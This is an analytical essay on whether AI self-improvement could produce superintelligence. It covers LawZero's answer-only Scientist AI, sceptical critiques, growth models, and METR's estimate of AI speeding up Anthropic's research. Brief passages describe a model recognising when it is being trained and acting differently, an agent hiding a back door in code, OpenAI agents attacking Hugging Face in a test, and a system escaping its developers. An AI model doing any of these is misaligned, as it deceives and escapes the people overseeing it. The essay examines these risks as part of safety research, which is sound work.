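Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It has since published mostly theory. Its safety case of July 2026 lists the requirements for sorting data into facts and records but gives no finished method, and it leaves the main empirical tests to future work.

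LawZero lists one experiment among its research, on existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. While a model read one sentence of a text, the researchers blanked out part of its internal activity or added random noise to it. They then asked the model which sentence had been affected. The models could tell, often with perfect accuracy. Engineers have used the same kind of blanking during training, so a model might learn to recognise when it is being trained. That is a good reason to want a machine with no motive to behave differently in training, but the experiment doesn't show that a Scientist AI would lack that motive.

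The 2025 plan also included a version that could be ready sooner, in which engineers would adapt an existing language model to explain and estimate the risks of a proposed action. This guardrail might keep whatever human drives the model had picked up from its training text. Engineers would have to build the full version from scratch. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), an outside review, notes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or differ greatly from the usual way of training leading models. LawZero therefore can't simply borrow the leading companies' methods, and it has far less money than they do.

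### Designing the next machine

Bengio and colleagues also want the Scientist AI to help people find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. This brings self-improvement back into the proposal. An agent asked for the same help might slip a back door into the code, but a machine without goals would have no reason to. They think people may need a safe agent to defend against a dangerous one. Their proposal is close to Good's hope that the machine would tell people how to keep it under control, but they also try to give people a reason to believe the answer.

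Answers alone could speed up AI research. The system might suggest a better training method, which engineers could use to train a better answer-only system, and they could then put their next question to that one. This loop could begin before research is fully automated. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts AI that only improves the next model's training data as a form of this loop. Drexler also saw no need for a self-improving agent. In his scheme, improving AI is one more service, and each round of improvement produces better services for people to use.

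People would stay in the loop, which would slow it down and give them chances to stop it. But they would need to check each design well, because its flaws could pass to the next. If every new design had a 1 per cent chance of a serious, unnoticed flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw in twenty generations would be about 18 per cent. The later designs would probably also be the hardest to check.

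How people choose between designs matters too. A company would normally release two versions, see which one's forecasts came true more often, and develop that one further. Over many generations this could favour systems that make self-fulfilling forecasts, even if no single round of training rewarded them. Under the safety case, developers must not use what happens after a release to choose which system to keep, though it may enter later training data as ordinary facts. A Scientist AI could help design its successor under that rule, but its makers would have to give up one of the most natural ways of telling which successor is better.

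The successor doesn't have to be another answer-only system either. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its current research includes extensions that act. It would put the actions in separate code that people can inspect, and the guardrail would check the actions. But its safety case doesn't cover the more capable agents that people might build this way.

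## The sceptical view: the picture itself is mistaken

Bengio wants a superintelligence that only answers questions, and the companies he criticises want one that acts, but both expect somebody to build one. So do most people who look forward to utopia and most who fear extinction. Some critics think this expectation is mistaken, though few of them think AI is unimportant. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It criticises both utopian and dystopian writers for treating AI as something "akin to a separate species".

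### Clever at what?

Good assumed that a machine could be better than people at intellectual work in general, and that this would make it better at designing machines. The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the first assumption in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He thinks intelligence is a fit between a mind and its body, upbringing, tools and problems, rather than a quantity that engineers can increase. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. Improving the brain alone, he wrote, is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

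He offered several kinds of evidence:

- Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence.
- A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and little knowledge to work with.
- People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, or solve most of its outstanding problems.
- According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems.

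The theorem is the weakest of these arguments. Suppose you list every possible sequence of four coin tosses and count each equally. Two begin with three heads, and one of those ends in heads and the other in tails, so after three heads, predicting heads and predicting tails are each right half the time. But Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), points out that the real world isn't like that list, because its patterns tend to continue. His example is a rule that goes back to Laplace, which says that after *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds. The rule can learn any bias a coin might have, but it can't detect that a coin is strictly alternating, which a person would notice. So in our world people are more general than Laplace's rule,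 and something else could be more general than people.

Yudkowsky also has a good answer to the argument about people with high IQs. Human brains are all much the same size and design, so we can infer little about what is possible from the best human performance. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying any human games, and became far better than any human player.

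Chollet's argument about upbringing is stronger. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and that this didn't stop humans from becoming much cleverer than chimpanzees. Yet people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without building anything like a rocket, so a large part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees must come from accumulated knowledge. A superhuman brain raised in the jungle would be held back by its lack of this knowledge, but a language model's training gives it a large share of what people have written down.

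Another part of the essay is out of date. Chollet wrote that the AI systems of 2017 were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", and AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* used his argument to support its claim that "we only have narrow AI". Companies now sell general models that write programs, translate and do research mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and others that converted a 500,000-line program to a different programming language in under two weeks. Chollet also wrote that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920, a claim that would be hard to make about 2026.

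Mathematics suits a machine without a body, though, because nearly everything a mathematician needs is on paper and a computer can check the result. Success there doesn't show that the same system could run a hospital. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophy paper, argues that excellent results on one type of task don't justify assuming broad ability elsewhere, and that a silly mistake doesn't rule out outstanding general intelligence.

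The writer Kevin Kelly goes further. The New Atlantis quotes his claim that intelligence has more than one dimension, "so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." This doesn't follow, because one can be better on every dimension. Someone who beats you at all ten events in a decathlon is a better athlete than you, however the events are weighted. Superintelligence requires a machine that is far better than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, and judging that doesn't require combining them into a single score.

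### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang criticised the idea that a program could improve itself over and over. In "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 article for the *New Yorker*, he considered compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. If you write a compiler that produces very fast programs, but have only a poor old compiler to translate it with, your new compiler will work but run slowly. You can then give it its own code, and it will produce a faster copy of itself. Doing this again gains you nothing, because the copy contains the same ideas as the original, and somebody has to think of a better idea before it can improve further.

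Chiang thinks better ideas come from civilisation as a whole. People invented writing, numerals and printing, each of which made later people better at inventing, without anyone rewriting their own brain. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang, mostly accepts this, but adds that his title, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", is true of computers "left to their own devices".

The compiler in Chiang's example stops improving because it can't do research, whereas Good's machine could by definition. The example therefore shows that rewriting code isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, but not that an explosion is impossible. AI has since learned to do some of what the compiler couldn't, including most of the programming at the big AI companies.

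In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what exactly improves itself, and argues that recent gains in mathematics and programming owe much to one training method. Engineers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, find the text that led to correct answers, and train the model to write more text like it. The method needs a signal that can replace human judgement, such as whether a program passes its tests. There is no answer key for whether a research question is worth asking.

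He cites a study that gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own experiments without seeing the papers, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents could do the engineering but did badly at nearly everything else, and they kept going with approaches that had plainly failed.

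This is useful evidence about the agents of 2026, but a poor basis for claiming a permanent limit. Narayanan's own group found similar weaknesses in creativity and judgement, but he sets them aside in his argument because developers might overcome them soon. Salvaggio's point about signals should hold for longer. A company can measure whether its new model scores higher than the old one, but people still have to decide whether the score measures anything they want.

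### Many machines, or machines with people

If civilisations improve themselves and individuals don't, perhaps engineers could build something like a civilisation. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and one of their four routes to it is a large collective of AI agents. They estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If that lasted ten years, companies could run ten billion copies of today's AI for each one they run now, which is more than the number of people on earth.

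Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a given task to fall at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and $1,000 in ten.

Copies of one expert may all make the same mistakes, a weakness that these figures don't show. If eleven experts are each wrong 30 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be wrong only about 8 per cent of the time, whereas eleven copies that make identical mistakes will still be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Salvaggio thinks that agents with the same training tend to converge like this, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Narayanan sees something similar among human scientists, who individually produce more work while their collective progress slows by most measures. He expects AI to make this worse, because everyone uses much the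 same models, which makes their ideas more alike.

Communication is also a difficulty. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who were led by four chess masters and coordinated through an online forum. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that people pool their intelligence badly because speech is slow. Machines might do better, but a faster connection wouldn't help eleven copies of the same expert.

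The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, said in a talk described in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, as a collective system that includes people, other living things and their environment. He warned that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. He may be right about that, but calling society superintelligent doesn't prevent anyone from building Good's machine. On Genewein and colleagues' definition, that machine would have to outperform large human organisations.

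Consulting a collective would still be different from consulting a single oracle. An answer from ten thousand agents would be more like a report from a government department than a reply from a sage. Each agent might be honest about its own part while none could explain the whole, and questioning any one agent would tell people little about what the rest were doing.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, propose keeping people involved in improving AI. They think a machine that improves itself without people is neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence. They want developers to measure how well AI systems help human researchers choose problems, design experiments and find errors, and then to train the systems in those skills, as developers have already done with programming. They want people to become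 more capable along with the machines, and call the result "co-superintelligence".

Weston and Foerster give two reasons why people and AI should do research faster together. They are currently good at different things, and AI isn't yet ready to do all the research alone. Weston and Foerster more or less admit that both reasons are temporary, since they expect AI to outpace us in more and more respects. In chess, a person and a computer together could for some years beat a computer alone, but the best programs now gain almost nothing from human help. If AI research goes the same way, people will be there for safety and will slow the work down. A company that keeps them will then fall behind one that doesn't, unless both agree to keep them. Weston and Foerster also expect that their method, if it succeeds, will lead to a system that can improve itself, so they are proposing a safer way to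 reach Good's machine, not arguing that it is impossible.

### Who gains from the story

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the hopes and fears about superintelligence come from the same group of movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the group's ideal of a perfected humanity back to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" lets companies gather power and avoid answering for the harm their products already do. Good's writing gives them some support, since his fallback was to breed exceptional people if machine intelligence turned out to have a limit.

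Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an interview in which Chiang put the argument more simply, saying that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it against us. Salvaggio could point to a report that METR, an independent evaluator, published in November 2026, which credited AI with most of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Anthropic had commissioned the report and removed the evidence that METR found most useful. The company was also about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

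Anthropic's financial interest is a good reason to check what it says, but not a reason to believe the opposite. People without that interest have also taken superintelligence seriously. Turing and Good had no stake in an AI company, and Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop trying to build it.

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) gave AI very little chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts thought it more likely, but still improbable. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

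People who ignored every forecast from someone with something to sell would not have been misled about Musk's robotaxis, but they would have been unprepared for the gold medals. The medals weaken the claim that talk of rapid progress is only marketing. They give much less support to forecasts that AI will end disease or humanity, because anyone can see whether a machine has reached a medal standard, but nobody has yet been able to check those forecasts. Gebru and Torres's practical advice still holds, whatever the motives of the people selling AI. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, rather than a machine that is supposed to know everything. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what will cross it, but nobody can list in advance what people will ask an oracle that takes any question.

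### Capability and its uses

Narayanan and Kapoor's sceptical argument has held up best, because it doesn't require AI to stop improving. They call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" "slippery concepts" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and use capability and power instead. For example, a system may be capable of diagnosing every patient in a country without having the power to treat any of them.

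Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, distinguishes four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people start to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of doing so is well known. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

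AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow adoption and the speed limits. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, which gives the paper some support, though it is less clear what those companies have gained.

Programming is the best test, because programmers adopted AI early and in large numbers. Narayanan reports that output has not exploded and software engineers have not become obsolete, although many people had hoped or feared that both would happen once AI could write nearly all the code. Teams release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are any better off. Problems such as hard-to-maintain code and burnt-out staff are still coming to light. Narayanan has a theory to defend, and he admits that the precedent guarantees nothing about AI research.

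Coding can speed up much more than releases do because it is only part of the work. Suppose writing code is a third of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, checking it and getting people to agree. If coding became three times as fast and nothing else changed, releases would rise by about 29 per cent. Even if coding took no time at all, they would rise by only 50 per cent.

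Even where AI speeds up the work, society may not gain much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite law and scientific research, where competition turns the gains into an arms race. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a case write twice as many documents, neither client is more likely to win, and the judge has twice as much to read.

So far, then, the claim that AI changes life slowly holds up, but some of Narayanan and Kapoor's related claims look weaker. They thought there were relatively few real-world tasks at which AI could far outperform people, as it does in chess, and research mathematics now looks like another such task. They also made two testable predictions, that trained people would keep up with AI at forecasting events such as elections and at persuading people to act against their own interests.

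Slow change can still be very large. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the sceptics are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But she objects that the question is whether AI will alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The sceptics could accept this without giving up their main argument, which is about how change happens and leaves open how large it will eventually be.

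The sceptical claim that AI's benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, not when they develop it, is harder to defend. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, though no hospital or government had adopted them. Slow institutions protect the public from products that have to pass through them, but much less from a system that escapes from its developer's computers.

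AI companies also face the fewest obstacles to using AI, since they can put a new model to work on their own research as soon as it exists. Narayanan doesn't think this makes an intelligence explosion likely, because he argues that people will still do the essential work that falls between tasks and can't be specified well enough to hand over. But he and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends their framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. He would have regulators focus more on research loops that run without people than on limiting computing power, because such a loop could remove the human bottleneck that he relies on to keep AI under control.

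## Does self-improvement pass a threshold and then speed up?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only while people still do some essential part of AI research. If machines did all of it, the outcome would depend on how much further progress each improvement makes possible. Good's argument lacks a premise about this, and he had no way to measure it in 1965. Philosophers and economists have since stated the premise precisely, and an AI company released the first detailed figures in 2026.

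### The missing premise

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument from three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
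4. So there will be superintelligence.

He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. His condition for every step was that nothing, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't either, since beyond some point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning, which produced today's AI, looks much more promising.

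Most of the difficulty is in the third premise, which needs a *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine in a series were 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the forty-ninth would be over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. But if the gains kept halving, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, no machine would ever exceed those people's intelligence by more than about 21 per cent.

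Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he leans towards proportionality. He argues that small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This shows that a cleverer designer makes a better machine, but not that a machine designed by someone like Turing would surpass him by as much as he surpassed everyone else.

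His better defence is that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, for enough generations to reach superintelligence. So a sceptic who proves that returns must eventually fall has not refuted him.

Doubts about whether intelligence is a single quantity don't refute him either. Chalmers restates the argument in terms of any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that improves with the first. The link between the two is a separate assumption. Machines might become extremely good at writing AI software while barely improving at predicting wars or making peace. People who want an oracle should care most about this link, because most of them want answers about subjects other than AI software.

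### Doubling times

A growth law of the kind economists use for research turns the proportionality thesis into arithmetic. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a given set of computers. If AI does all the research, research effort grows in step with *A*, and

dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β)

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up growth, so that doubling the effort makes *A* grow 2^λ times as fast. β measures how quickly research gets harder. Each time *A* doubles, a further gain of 1 per cent needs 2^β times as much progress from the researchers. Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, which means the doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β and longer if it is smaller.

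Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and β is 1. The next table gives the length of each doubling in months:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 | about 46 |
| λ = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| λ = 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 | about 81 |

With λ at 1.2, an endless series of doublings takes only about 93 months in total, so the curve goes to infinity within that time. The software also keeps improving with λ at 0.8, but its growth keeps slowing.

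Chalmers describes a more extreme case, which he calls a speed explosion and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series of doublings fits within four years.

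The growth law has no threshold of ability, because growth speeds up from any starting level if λ is larger than β and from none if λ is smaller. But the law describes the case where AI does all the research. When people did all of it, better software added nothing to the research effort, so there was no feedback loop. If there is a threshold, it must come from the handover of research from people to machines.

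Nothing real becomes infinite, so with λ at 1.2 the law must fail before the ninety-third month. Computers need chips and electricity. Software has limits too, since a program that must read a million records can't finish before it has read them. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, and Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to bend the curve into an S. They add that nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research. Growth could still become dangerous before it levels off. Five doublings would make the software 32 times as good, and twenty would make it about a million times as good.

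### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

The best-known dispute about returns is between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) begins with a nuclear pile, as Turing did, but uses figures from a real one. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's pile at the University of Chicago reached a *k* of 1.0006, meaning that each neutron led on average to slightly more than one new neutron. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

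He had time to do this because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, *k* was only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, but delay matters in research too. A self-improvement loop that only rewrites software has much less delay than one that must wait for a new chip factory to be built.

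He then describes three possibilities. In the "fizzle", each gain in ability needs exponentially more computing. If a million units of work produce an improvement equal to the natural logarithm of a million, which is 13.81551, then reinvesting that improvement raises the figure only to 13.81552. In the "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, but each AI contributes only a tiny part. In the "explosion", one system reinvests its gains so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

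Yudkowsky favours the explosion and attributes roughly the second view to Hanson, although he notes that Hanson had not confirmed this as a fair account. The two agree that growth would speed up enormously. Hanson had predicted that the world economy, which now takes decades to double, would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year. They disagree about whether one machine, or its owner, could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

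Yudkowsky argues from evolution that better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified", and it concerns natural selection rather than engineering. His better argument is that the people who invented farming, science and computers could not use the proceeds to buy themselves larger or faster brains, but an AI could. Past economic growth may therefore be a poor guide to what an AI would achieve.

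The philosopher David Thorstad argued in a 2024 paper, "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", that self-improvement would fizzle out. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, or about 33 million times. Nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance.

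How damaging this is depends on the units. If a chess program gains the same number of rating points from every doubling of hardware, its rating rises linearly with the number of doublings, but its odds of beating its old self rise exponentially, because each gain multiplies them by the same factor. Chalmers had already noticed that an argument for an explosion can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on the logarithm of that measure. Self-improvement depends on how much more research the better machine does, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure.

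### Harder ideas and scarce computers

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, estimated that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over the same period, chips improved more than a million times. If an 18-fold increase in effort was enough to offset the extra difficulty, then β was only about a fifth of λ, which makes the finding weaker evidence against an explosion than the 18-fold figure suggests.

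Progress in chips did not explode because chips don't do research, so the number of researchers rose with budgets rather than with the number of transistors. If AI software were as responsive to effort as chip design was, and did its own research, the growth law would predict an explosion. Bloom and colleagues' result therefore shows that research gets harder, meaning β is larger than zero, but not that β is larger than λ. Comparing the two for AI requires evidence from AI research itself.

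Computing power may be a more serious obstacle. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and ten times as many researchers with the same computers would spend much of their time waiting. Suppose labour and computing matter equally and the supply of computers is fixed. Doubling the labour then multiplies total effort by only about 1.4, which halves λ. If λ was 1.2, it becomes 0.6, and each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. This alone would make progress slow down instead of speeding up. But better software might let the same computers run more experiments, and a better researcher might need fewer of them.

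In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. They used figures on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implied that extra researchers can, but another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that they can't. Both versions used data from the same four companies, so the answer depended on how the economists modelled experiments.

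### Figures from inside one company

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay, reports how far the company's own Claude models had taken over its research. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic suspects that this is also too high.

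Outside estimates are lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code would more than double each researcher's output if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. METR (2026) reported in May that people it surveyed about AI use at work put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, though they thought they were three times as fast. Also in May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports was little evidence of the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and its wording.

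Anthropic also tested its models on parts of research:

- Claude had to make a program that trains a small AI model run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.
- Two human researchers spent a week on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.
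- Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64 per cent of the time. Five months earlier, the best model had managed 51 per cent.

In the first two tests, people set the goal and the measure of success, which suits AI systems well, as Salvaggio would expect. The second test's result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The third test comes closer to testing judgement, but Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better than the person's choice only about 20 per cent of the time.

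Anthropic also writes that overall progress is accelerating, because the length of the software tasks that AI can complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. Its examples don't clearly show this. Claude could complete tasks of up to four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. The first increase is about 22-fold and the second eightfold, so the doublings became slower across these three models. Three models are too few to settle the matter, and showing acceleration would require a better measurement.

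### METR's measurement

In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between August and October its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It relied mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

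Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

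METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. There was still at least one bottleneck, since Anthropic had reported that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

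METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is plausible and fits the conclusion, since a company with no useful methods would have none to hide. But the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, so outsiders have to take the most important step on trust.

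Anthropic's public statements were a little behind its private estimates. In its August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning line, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. The line is somewhat arbitrary, since nothing special happens to the research when the pace doubles.

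A doubling may sound modest next to eight times as much code. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies far more help from AI than it seems to, and her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI gets better both because companies use more computing and because researchers find better methods. If AI sped up only the methods, they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
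2. Finding methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure must be higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve, which is surprisingly close. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She takes the result as a sign that superintelligence may be close. A sceptic could instead conclude that if researchers have to become ten times as productive to double the pace of progress, something other than labour is holding it back.

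### What the forecasters did with it

METR's report had its greatest effect on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research that year. The group's most important milestone is when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

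The forecasters used several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, even without further acceleration. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gave mid-2028. A simple model by Tom Davidson gave superintelligence within about a year, assuming that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The group's own detailed model gave February 2027 for its milestone when they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. They took the 1.7 figure from METR.

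This last date deserves the least weight. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November. When something that unlikely happens, the model may be wrong in a way that discarding most of its runs doesn't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion. Their forecasts also don't independently confirm METR's finding, because that report was their biggest reason for changing their minds.

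The group has often revised its forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the dates hardly moved, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt somewhat more confident. The largest change came less than three months later.

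To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo also publish their mistakes. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. By November they thought the speed-up in AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Their forecasts are careful guesses by people who follow the evidence closely. They deserve attention, but they aren't reliable enough to plan around a particular month.

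### A threshold or a slope?

METR found that progress was faster in one period than in the one before it. An intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep rising because of the progress already made. A single speedup and a self-sustaining one are easy to confuse, because handing work to machines speeds up research once, regardless of the returns to research.

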